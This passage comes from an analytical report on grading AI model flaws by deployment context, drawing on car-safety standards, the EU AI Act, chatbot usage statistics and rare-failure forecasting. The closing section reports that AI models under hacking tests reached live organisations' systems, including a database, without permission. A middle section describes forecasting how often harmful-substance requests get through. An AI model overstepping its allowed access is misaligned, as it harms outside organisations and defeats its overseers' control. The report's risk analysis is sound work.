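The method also depends on how engineers define the situations. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which covers driverless vehicles in a depot, defines four situations for each hazard by combining two speed ranges (below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph) with two kinds of traffic (with and without restrictions on people walking in the area). Other engineers could have divided the situations differently, and *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) warns against very fine divisions because they can lower the rating.

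Controllability is harder to transfer because it assumes a driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* calls it potentially problematic for vehicles that have none. An AI agent that acts without asking anyone raises the same difficulty. A grader could give it the worst controllability class by default, or count automatic safeguards, such as a spending limit, in place of the driver.

ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the rating procedure, excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing has broken. A language model that writes the wrong unit usually hasn't broken. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers AI in cars and includes harm from outputs that aren't good enough, but it addresses the risk at the level of the vehicle, so the context for an AI component is still the car.

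### One flaw in three deployments

The invented model that confuses units can now be graded in three named deployments. The table uses the severity categories and codes from Khlaaf's work, but its facts and probabilities are all invented.

| Deployment | Worst credible outcome | Remaining checks | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework help: pupils ask for help with written physics problems | A pupil learns a wrong conversion and loses marks | The pupil, the teacher and the answer key | 4A |
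| Clinic notes: the model drafts notes and prescriptions from recorded consultations | A patient dies of an overdose | The doctor who signs and the pharmacist who dispenses | 1D |
| Ordering agent: the model buys supplies for a hotel kitchen without asking for approval | A five-figure bill for 5 kilograms of saffron instead of 5 grams | A supplier who queries the order | 3B |

The flaw is the same in every row, but its severity ranges from the bottom of the scale to the top. The context-free argument would give all three deployments the clinic's grade. Grading each deployment separately lets a homework company put the error on an ordinary repair list without first proving that no hospital uses the same model.

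Some checks affect how likely a harm is, and others affect how severe it can be. If the clinic loses its pharmacist, a death becomes more likely, so the code might move from 1D to 1C, which means stopping at once. If the hotel limits the agent to $500 an order, the largest possible loss shrinks and the severity drops from category 3 to category 4. Another grader can easily confirm that a payment system rejects orders above $500, but it is much harder to confirm how often a tired doctor reads a draft before signing it.

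Khlaaf's list of the roles people play in overseeing an AI system is useful for the clinic. It distinguishes correcting errors from taking the blame and from being merely a "warm body". She argues that a vague reference to a human in the loop obscures the risk. If the doctor's signature mainly settles who is liable, the grader shouldn't count it as a strong check.

The safety of the homework deployment depends on how its domain is described. A pupil who uses the assistant to measure out chemicals for an experiment at home is also doing homework. If the written domain covers only problems on paper, this use falls outside it, and somebody has to block it or grade it. The Codex team listed a related hazard, that people might use a coding tool for open-ended tasks unrelated to code.

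The description of a deployment also has to state its size. Under the invented figures used earlier, a death from this flaw is improbable at a single clinic without a pharmacist, but a company that sells the note-taking software to 10,000 such clinics should expect ten deaths a year. The US military standard from which Khlaaf takes her probability levels describes each level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. The clinic and the software company can therefore give the same flaw different codes without contradicting each other, as long as each records which description it used.

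### The European argument about high-risk uses

European lawmakers had a version of the same dispute while writing the AI Act. The Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. A general-purpose model can be put to any of these uses, and lawmakers disagreed about whether that made the model itself high-risk.

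The Council of the EU, which represents member-state governments, answered mostly yes in the text it agreed in December 2022. A general-purpose system that *may* be used as a high-risk system or a component of one would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, once the European Commission had adapted them for general-purpose systems. Providers could have avoided this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, but the exclusion had to be made in good faith and would fail if they had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

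This comes close to writing context-free grading into law, because one possible high-risk use decides how all the system's other uses are classified. In a 2023 paper on regulating ChatGPT and similar models, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and two co-authors objected that developers would have to manage the risks of every possible high-risk use, most of them hypothetical. They considered this practically impossible and feared that only the largest companies could afford to try. They wanted most of the rules to apply to concrete high-risk applications instead of the pre-trained model.

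Their objection is strong on assessment, because a developer will find it hard to estimate the risk in a particular clinic, but it is weaker on responsibility. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was among those who argued in 2023 that developers of general-purpose models shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer. A small company that builds clinic software cannot retrain the model to stop confusing units, so a rule that applies only to the application leaves the company to manage a flaw that somebody else made.

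Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and their co-authors proposed assessing risk by scenario. They objected that the Act's risk categories depend on broad fields of application, so a trivial use and a dangerous one in the same field could get the same classification. Their method borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which breaks risk down into the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the response. The assessor considers how these factors interact in a realistic scenario, then applies a proportionality test, a legal method for weighing competing values such as safety and the system's benefits.

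For the wrong-unit error in clinic notes, the hazard is the wrong dose and the exposed people are the clinic's patients. Their vulnerability depends on how many are infants or have failing kidneys, and the response includes the pharmacist. Vulnerability is useful to add to the carmakers' three scales because the same overdose can be harmless to an adult and fatal to a baby. But the method doesn't determine which scenarios to assess, and a general-purpose model has different scenarios in each context where it is used.

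The final Act mostly ties the high-risk classification to a system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties. This would probably apply to someone who turns a general writing assistant into a product that recommends drug doses. The model's developer must give certain technical information to companies that build on the model. Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic" risks, which don't depend on one intended purpose.

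For high-risk systems, then, the law names a context, and engineers have begun to describe it in more detail. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses operational design domains to help show that such systems comply with the Act.

Tying the grade to a particular deployment gives providers a reason to describe their products narrowly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that companies may game the definitions in classification schemes to reduce their regulatory burden, and that general-purpose systems don't fit easily into one category. They add that assessors have to look beyond intended uses, although methods for anticipating misuse are immature and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. For example, a doctor might type a dosing question into an ordinary chat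 assistant, and the invented flaw could kill someone even though nobody sold the assistant for that purpose.

### Who knows what

Whatever the legal arrangement, the information needed for a grade is usually split between companies. The developer can find out how often the model confuses units, whether it makes more errors with micrograms than with grams, and whether a new version has fixed the problem. The clinic's software supplier knows where the model's output goes, and the clinic knows whether anyone reads it. In the earlier formula, the developer mainly supplies *N*. The people who use the output supply *h_c*, the chance that an error does a particular harm in a given context, so neither side can compute the product alone.

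Developers and deployers aren't always separate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some companies both develop models and sell products built on them, and that customers who fine-tune a model become partly its producers. They found no standard way to list which components a product depends on or who is responsible at each connection. A customer who doesn't know which model its software uses can't tell whether a reported flaw affects that software.

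Wei and Heim looked at how other industries collect safety information that is scattered in this way. Pesticides are their best parallel, because a chemical passes through many hands and can harm both the worker who sprays it and the family that eats the crop. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies all help report and share data. Aviation is simpler but still uses many channels. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and some added details about collisions the regulator already knew of.

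Reporting systems can be organised in two main ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, while the US system for reporting problems with medicines has one channel with different forms for different people. Wei and Heim think AI could copy either. Where there are several systems, they think information needs to flow between them, and one option they describe is a common reporting standard for government, industry and non-profit groups.

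Most of these examples concern events, where the report includes the context. With a flaw, the developer and the deployer each need information from the other. For the wrong-unit flaw, a useful report from the developer would state which units and kinds of request cause the error, how often it occurs in tests, which versions have it, and what use the developer assumed when choosing a provisional grade. The clinic's software supplier would reply, stating who checks the output and whether anything acts on it automatically. The supplier's grade would then apply to its own product, much as a CVSS environmental score does, and the developer could use the replies to decide how quickly to fix the model.

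Companies may not want to send such replies. A supplier that admits in writing that no pharmacist checks its prescriptions gives a patient's lawyer evidence to use against it. Wei and Heim found that systems for learning from incidents rarely work well for assigning blame, since people hesitate to report to an agency that might fine them. They suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems.

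### A flaw found before any deployment exists

Developers often find flaws during testing, when there are no customers to ask about deployment. A strict rule against grading without a deployment context would leave these flaws ungraded when they are easiest to fix.

Car parts raise the same problem. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, makers of electronic components often didn't know how a carmaker would use their parts or what other parts would surround them. ISO 26262 lets them develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed for an assumed vehicle. Renesas, a chip maker that develops most of its safety products this way, says such a part can go into various vehicle systems if its integrators can establish that the assumptions are valid there.

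Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists the documents that accompany such a part. They cover the conditions the maker expects the final system to meet, such as the integrity level and any safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle, as well as the expected physical environment and connections. A safety manual tells the carmaker how to install, configure and test the part. The maker also analyses assumed hazards from typical uses.

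A developer could do the same for the wrong-unit flaw. Before release, it might write down its assumptions that a person or an ordinary program will check every quantity before anyone acts on it, and that nobody will use the model to calculate doses. The worst credible outcome might then be a moderate financial loss, which gives severity 3. The note-taking company would read the second assumption, see that its product violates it, and grade the flaw again for clinics. Readers can use the written assumptions to tell when the grade no longer applies to them, which they can't do with a plain context-free grade.

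The developer could also assume a more demanding use, as chip makers do when they design a part to level D so that it suits almost any car. This is harder for a model, because a chip maker can build to the target and produce evidence of meeting it, while a developer that has already found a unit error can't be as confident of removing it. Assuming that hospitals will use the model would just give the flaw the top grade again.

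Written assumptions are useful only if somebody checks them. Carmakers have engineers whose job is to read safety manuals, yet *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC* found that the standard lacks a systematic process for putting the idea into practice. A student who connects a model to a pharmacy's website probably won't read a safety manual. A developer could also assume away every dangerous use to get a low grade. The good-faith condition in the Council's 2022 text would be a sensible safeguard, because an assumption wouldn't count if the developer had reason to believe that people would ignore it.

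When members of the public use a chat assistant directly, the company that made the model also runs the deployment, so there is no separate integrator, like a carmaker, to check whether its assumptions hold. A parent asking about a child's medicine and a cook asking about saffron use the same interface. However, the company has a record of what people type there, so it knows more about how its product is used than any chip maker knows about the cars that will carry its parts.

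## Can usage statistics set the limit?

A company that runs a chat assistant can measure how much of the assistant's use falls in each context. A grader could use those shares to limit a grade without picking a single deployment. One way is to average the harm over all contexts, weighted by share of use. Another is to keep the worst-case rule but ignore any context below a minimum share.

### Averaging over contexts

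The average is called usage-weighted severity. It multiplies the share of errors, the chance of harm and the severity from the earlier formula, and adds up the results for all contexts:

*U* = Σ *q_c* × *h_c* × *s_c*

The severities have to be numbers on one scale. The US military's system-safety standard puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category, so the table below counts each death as $10 million. The table reuses the invented figures for the wrong-unit flaw and assumes that errors in all other settings do no harm.

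| Setting | Share of the errors | Chance of the harm | Severity | Contribution per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cooking | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Freight paperwork | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Clinics | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1.00 |
| Water treatment | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $0.01 |

The usage-weighted severity is $1.71 per error. It is bounded, because an average cannot exceed the worst harm in it. It also stays at $1.71 however much use grows, provided the mix of uses stays the same. Nobody has to decide whether the mass poisoning is credible, since it adds only a cent to the average.

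But an average of $1.71 per error makes the wrong-unit flaw look trivial, even though it kills ten people a year at 100 million errors. A bug that wasted a few minutes of every user's time could have the same average. The average can also fall while the deaths continue. If pupils start using the model for homework and errors grow from 100 million to 1 billion a year, with all the extra ones harmless, the average drops to $0.17, but the clinics still make 100,000 errors and ten patients still die each year.

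The result also depends heavily on the severity scale. Suppose the grader uses the level numbers from the scale in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey, where the wasted meal is a 1, the $50,000 loss a 2, the death a 3 and the mass poisoning a 4. The wasted meals then make up more than 99% of the total and the deaths about 0.003%, so removing every clinic would hardly change the total. When harm is measured in dollars, the clinics account for more than half of the total. A grader who insists on an average should therefore use a scale on which a death counts for far more than three wasted meals, and should publish each contribution alongside the total.

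### Ignoring rare contexts

The worst-case rule can be limited to contexts that account for a minimum share of the errors. A 1% minimum includes cooking and freight but excludes clinics and waterworks, so the worst credible outcome is a $50,000 loss. If the minimum is lowered to 0.1%, clinics are included and the worst credible outcome becomes a death.

Unlike the threshold of one expected case a year, a minimum share of usage doesn't account for the total number of uses. It also doesn't account for severity, so it excludes a rare use that kills people just as it excludes an equally rare one that results in a bad poem.

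Dividing use into very narrow categories can lower the grade, as it can with the carmakers' driving situations. "Health" might easily exceed 1% of use, while "drug doses for infants" might be far below it.

### How Anthropic counts the uses of Claude

Both methods need measured shares, and the companies that run the largest chat assistants publish some. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to study conversations without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, a model titles and describes each cluster, and the software then arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

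To test Clio, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team then ran Clio on a million real conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, and writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10%.

An accuracy of 94% is good enough for shares of that size but less reassuring for small ones. Random guessing scored 5%, which suggests about 20 categories. If the 6% of mistakes were spread evenly across them, each category would wrongly receive about 0.3% of all conversations. A category with a true share of 0.1% would then consist mostly of misclassified conversations.

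Clio also deliberately drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and any cluster whose description still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that is too small. At that threshold, a use that appears 40 times in a million conversations would not show up in the results, and neither would the invented waterworks, with one error in a million.

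The million conversations included none from customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans or from its API. A clinic's note-taking software would probably reach the model through the API, so the data probably omit the most dangerous common setting for the invented flaw. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They add that it covers only conversations and not what people do afterwards. It can therefore help estimate *q_c* but can't supply *h_c*.

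Anthropic's safety staff can see more than the public because, for safety work, they switch off the minimum cluster size, can trace results to individual accounts, and include some API traffic. They have also given clusters something like a severity score by having a model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. The team compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's automatic safety filters flagged it. The correlation was 0.71, and the disagreements were useful. For example, the filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. However, the ratings measure how concerning a conversation looks, so they can miss a wrong dose in a tidy clinical note.

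Anthropic also uses Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper in the series, matched conversations to tasks in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. It treated each task as a Clio cluster, so tasks with too few conversations were left out in the same way.

Later editions cover more, and the March 2026 report used a million conversations from Claude.ai and from Anthropic's own API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a newsletter article that compares the companies' studies, notes that API customers are much more likely than consumers to automate tasks. Adding the API therefore fills an important gap, since automation usually leaves fewer people to catch an error.

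For the March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled the week from 5 to 12 February, which would miss seasonal work such as mixing pesticides in spring. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled at a higher rate, enough to show hourly usage, and reported monthly figures separately for its API and for its chat and Cowork products.

### How OpenAI counts the uses of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and academic economists, is the largest published study of a chatbot's use. Language models labelled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards. By July 2025, some 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use.

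The study covered only consumer plans, so it omitted business, enterprise and education accounts. It also left out:

- people who said they were under 18
- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- conversations that users had deleted
- accounts that users had closed or OpenAI had banned

OpenAI had good reasons for most of these exclusions, but they probably remove dangerous contexts more often than harmless ones. Banned accounts are more likely than others to have tried something harmful, people may delete the conversations they least want anyone to read, and some harms are worse for children.

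OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication, OpenAI Signals. For the first version, it labelled 100,000 consumer messages a month. To protect privacy, it added random noise to the counts and combined rare work activities in the US data into an "other" group. It also rounded every share to three decimal places, so a use that makes up less than 0.05% of messages appears as 0.000.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) continues the series, and OpenAI publishes figures on business use separately. The new version uses a million messages a month from adults on consumer plans and excludes Enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). In September 2026, practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.1% of messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), published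 with the release, breaks down work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries.

Even the large shares are uncertain. The 2025 study found that seeking information had reached 24% of use by mid-2025, but Signals gives 18.3% for June 2025. Both used the same instructions for labelling messages, and Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the difference in the release. If two careful counts of one of the biggest categories differ by almost six percentage points, a grade that depends on whether a context accounts for 0.9% or 1.1% of use is unreliable.

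The categories are also much broader than deployment contexts. OpenAI's labelling scheme uses one label for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so a parent asking about a child's paracetamol gets the same label as someone asking about face cream. The label records the topic, but a grader also needs to know who is asking and whether anyone will check the answer.

### No cases in a million conversations

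Better categories would not remove the limit set by the size of the sample. Suppose a team examines *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no severe case. The true rate, *p*, can still be above zero. The usual way to set an upper bound is to find the rate at which a sample this size would contain no cases only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large samples the solution is about *p* = 3 / *n*. With no severe cases in a million conversations, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in a million. For a service with a billion conversations a week, that upper limit is about 3,000 severe cases a week, or 156,000 a year. The team can't tell from this sample whether the true weekly number is zero or 3,000.

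To lower the bound to one case a week, the team would need to examine all 3 billion conversations from a three-week period and find no cases.

The bound is looser for anyone who relies on published statistics. If the company drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, an outsider who sees no cluster of a certain kind knows only that the sample contained at most 49 such conversations. The 95% bound for 49 observed cases is about 62 in a million, or 62,000 conversations a week, which is about twenty times the bound available to the company's own staff.

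A random sample would probably include the invented wrong-unit flaw but almost certainly miss the ten conversations in which it leads to a death. A service with a billion conversations a week has 52 billion a year. If 100,000 of them contain a wrong unit in a clinic, a random sample of a million should include about two, with a 15% chance of including none. The chance that it includes any of the ten that lead to a death is about 1 in 5,000, and even then the text would not show that the patient later died.

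Usage data gives a grader better grounds for adding outcomes than for removing them. If the sample shows thousands of people asking for drug doses, the grader has good reason to include an overdose. But if a use is missing from the sample, that is weak evidence for excluding its harms unless the grader also knows that each instance of that use is unlikely to cause harm.

When that second fact is available, the bound can help set the limit. Suppose that nobody in the sample of a million asked about dosing a water supply, so there could be up to 156,000 such conversations a year. Suppose also that the model got the unit wrong in every one, and that a wrong unit led to a mass poisoning 1 time in 100,000. The expected number of poisonings would be at most 1.56 a year, slightly above the threshold of one. A sample of two million with no such conversations would halve that figure and exclude the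 poisoning. Another grader could check this reasoning, but it holds only for the kind of traffic that the company sampled.

### Users who show signs of a mental-health crisis

OpenAI's figures on users in distress are the best real example of a rare context with grave possible harms. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gives them as shares of weekly users and of messages. The table converts these shares to numbers of people using the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), and to numbers of messages using the 18 billion messages a week in July 2025.

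| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week (arithmetic) | Share of messages | Messages a week (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is somewhere between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week. The first row is the 0.07% that Gomez and colleagues cite, which excludes suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI's text. In the second row, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking, but the share of users doesn't.

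With a minimum share of 0.1%, suicidal planning counts if the grader measures users but not if the grader measures messages. Psychosis and mania fall below the minimum either way. They account for 0.01% of messages, which would have appeared as 0.000 in the first version of OpenAI Signals. OpenAI found these cases because it built classifiers to look for them, and general statistics on topics would not have prompted anyone to do that.

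The estimates could be far from the true figures. OpenAI calls them its current best estimates and warns that they may change materially and may not be comparable with later ones. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 users in every 10,000, the true share showing signs of psychosis or mania would be about 0.02%, or 160,000 people. The classifier also misses some cases, and correcting for those would raise the figure.

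These figures measure exposure and give little information about harm. Many of the people in the table would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. To estimate *h_c*, a grader would need to know how often the model responds badly and what happens next. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesired responses in its real traffic by 65%, but doesn't give the rate itself.

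OpenAI does give absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the updated model met the company's standard 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give the number of people the model fails each week, because OpenAI picked conversations that models were likely to handle badly, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The responses are also difficult to judge, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

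### Forecasting failures that are too rare to sample

A developer can learn more from each conversation by checking how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea to estimate how a model will behave over many more requests than anyone has tested.

Their method depends on the fact that a model can give different answers to the same request. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas might get a refusal 9,999 times and a useful answer once. Its elicitation probability, *p*, is then 1 in 10,000, although a tester who tried it once would almost certainly have recorded a pass. The forecast takes four steps:

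1. Collect a sample of requests, such as 1,000 attempts to get the chlorine instructions, and estimate *p* for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n* to estimate the highest score that the developer should expect among *n* requests.

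The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns, and for one of them the line in step 3 is approximately straight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used groups of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000.

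An error of a factor of ten is large for a grader, and the forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time, and its average error was a factor of about 250. In safety work, overestimating the danger is better than underestimating it, but grades that are usually too high can contribute to saturation.

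The team also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* requests gets a harmful answer when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance that at least one request succeeds can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed. If each of a billion requests had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. With 1,000 test requests, the average error here was equivalent to a factor of about 20.

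The hypothetical wrong-unit error would suit this method unusually well. Many different answers about chlorine could be useful, so estimating how often a model gives one requires repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. The wrong unit is a single word, so a developer could read its probability directly from the model at the point where it is about to write "grams" or "milligrams". With 1,000 real dosing questions from clinics, the developer could estimate the probability of a wrong unit on the worst question among a million, even if the model got all 1,000 right.

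The forecast still does not predict whether a nurse would notice the error. It also assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as later ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that mix changes, for example because users adapt to the model or put it to new uses. For clinics, the developer would need a representative sample of clinical requests, and Anthropic's agreements with some customers stop it from analysing their requests.

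Their tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the samples. A billion conversations a week is also a thousand times larger than a sample of a million, but the largest deployment they simulated had only 500,000 requests. They expect the method to work at larger scales but say that testing this would be prohibitively expensive. They also suggest running it during deployment, so that a developer could track the highest probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. A grader could use the same record to raise a flaw's grade before the first serious case.

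## Does tying the grade to context understate the worst cases?

A grade tied to context can be too low even when the grader is honest. The grader may describe the context in too much detail, people may use the model outside that context, the description may be wrong, or the same flaw may affect thousands of products.

### Splitting a situation until it looks rare

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, carmakers' safety standard for electronics, requires engineers to make sure that the detail in their list of driving situations does not lead to "an inappropriate lowering" of the integrity level. *SAHARA* (Kemmann, 2015), a doctoral thesis on hazard analysis, quotes this requirement and explains how the lowering happens.

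It happens through the exposure rating, which engineers can base on how much driving time a situation takes up. A situation that takes up 1% to 10% of driving time gets E3, and one below 1% gets E2. Suppose 4% of driving time is spent on unlit country roads at night (an invented figure). In the earlier headlight example, an engineer rated a failure there S3, E3 and C2, which gives level B. The engineer could replace this situation with seven, one for each day of the week. Each would take up about 0.6% of driving time, so the rating would fall to E2 and the level to A. The other situations in the example were already at level A or lower, so the company would now design the headlights to a lower standard, although driving conditions would be the same.

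Kemmann's remedy is to include in a situation every condition the fault needs to cause an accident, and no others. For a headlight failure, the description should include darkness, because the failure is harmless without it, but not the day of the week. The wording of a list can obscure which conditions are relevant. He points out that if an entry mentions "ice", nobody can tell whether the engineer meant cold air or a slippery road.

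Adding detail can also be legitimate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests adding factors to a scenario's definition when an estimate is too conservative, which may lower the exposure. ISO 26262 warns about this same edit. Under Kemmann's rule, a second engineer can judge it by asking whether the fault would still be dangerous without the added factor.

The rule is less effective for the invented wrong-unit flaw. At 100 million errors a year, the model contributes to ten expected deaths in clinics. If a grader divides these among twelve classes of drug, each class has 0.83 expected deaths on average, so most or all of them could fall below the threshold of one a year. This division passes Kemmann's test because the class of drug affects the danger, as a thousandfold overdose of a heart drug is more dangerous than one of a vitamin. The grade can therefore still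 leave out death. As with separate clinics, the remedy is to add up the deaths before applying the threshold.

A general-purpose model also gives graders many more ways to split its use into situations. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue that an ordinary car function has a manageable list of situations because drivers expect only a few things of it. An automated car has to drive itself from one place to another, and they call the number of relevant situations "virtually infinite" unless its operating domain is very limited. A chat assistant that answers questions on any subject is closer to the automated car.

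### Whisper in hospitals

Even a sensible description of the context can become inaccurate when people find new uses for a model. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, sometimes hallucinates sentences that nobody spoke.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened in nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank. This research archive has speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a control group without it. The team cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Because Whisper's inventions usually changed from one run to the next, the team looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and had more words than the human transcript, then checked those by hand.

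Koenecke and colleagues confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Across the two runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% of which included something the team considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false claim to authority. In one, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, and recordings with longer pauses were more likely to lead to invented text. The team thinks its count is probably too low, because its method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

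At a rate of 1.4% per segment, the chance of at least one invention grows with the length of the recording. If segments failed independently, a recording of 100 segments, or about 17 minutes, would have a 76% chance of containing one or more.

Hospitals adopted the model even though OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and recommended against using it for decisions where inaccuracy could have serious results. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla said the tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. Schellmann also worked on the AphasiaBank study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

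OpenAI may never have graded the severity of this flaw. A grade based on the uses OpenAI recommended would have excluded hospitals, and the worst credible outcome might have been a false quotation in a video's subtitles. In a hospital, the same flaw could add a drug that nobody prescribed to a patient's record. Even in subtitles, errors can go unnoticed, because deaf readers have no way to tell which lines Whisper made up, according to Burke and Schellmann's article.

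The 1.4% rate may not apply to Nabla's product. The company had adapted the model to medical language, using 7,000 hours of recorded medical encounters that it had annotated by hand, according to Health-ISAC's health-sector security newsletter, *Hacking Healthcare* (2024). Nabla also said that it had measures to suppress hallucinations, and it required clinicians to quickly edit and approve each note. However, the tool erased the original audio, so clinicians who doubted a sentence could check it only against memory, and outsiders could not measure the error rate in real visits. Burke and Schellmann document the flaw and its arrival in hospitals but no case of a patient harmed by it, so their report is better evidence that a context can change than of how bad the result was.

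The flaw has become less common in some tests but hasn't disappeared. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 problem segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated the model the month before. Newer tests use audio with no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote something for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that the same version did so for 86.88% of a different set of clips without speech, and they reduced this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.4%, which came from recordings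 of people talking, but they are relevant to clinics because a consultation includes silences while the doctor examines the patient.

### Tests that were not isolated

Sometimes the description of the context is wrong from the start. AI developers test their models' hacking skills by telling them to attack a pretend target in a supposedly closed environment. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside it, according to the news site News Anyway.

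Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases, dating back to April, in which its Claude models had entered organisations' live systems without permission. In the most serious case, the model gained access to a database the organisation used in its daily work. Two of the three organisations had not known about the intrusion. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that worked on the tests, had left them connected. Meta blamed a configuration mistake by the same firm for an incident in which a Meta model attacked another company's service.

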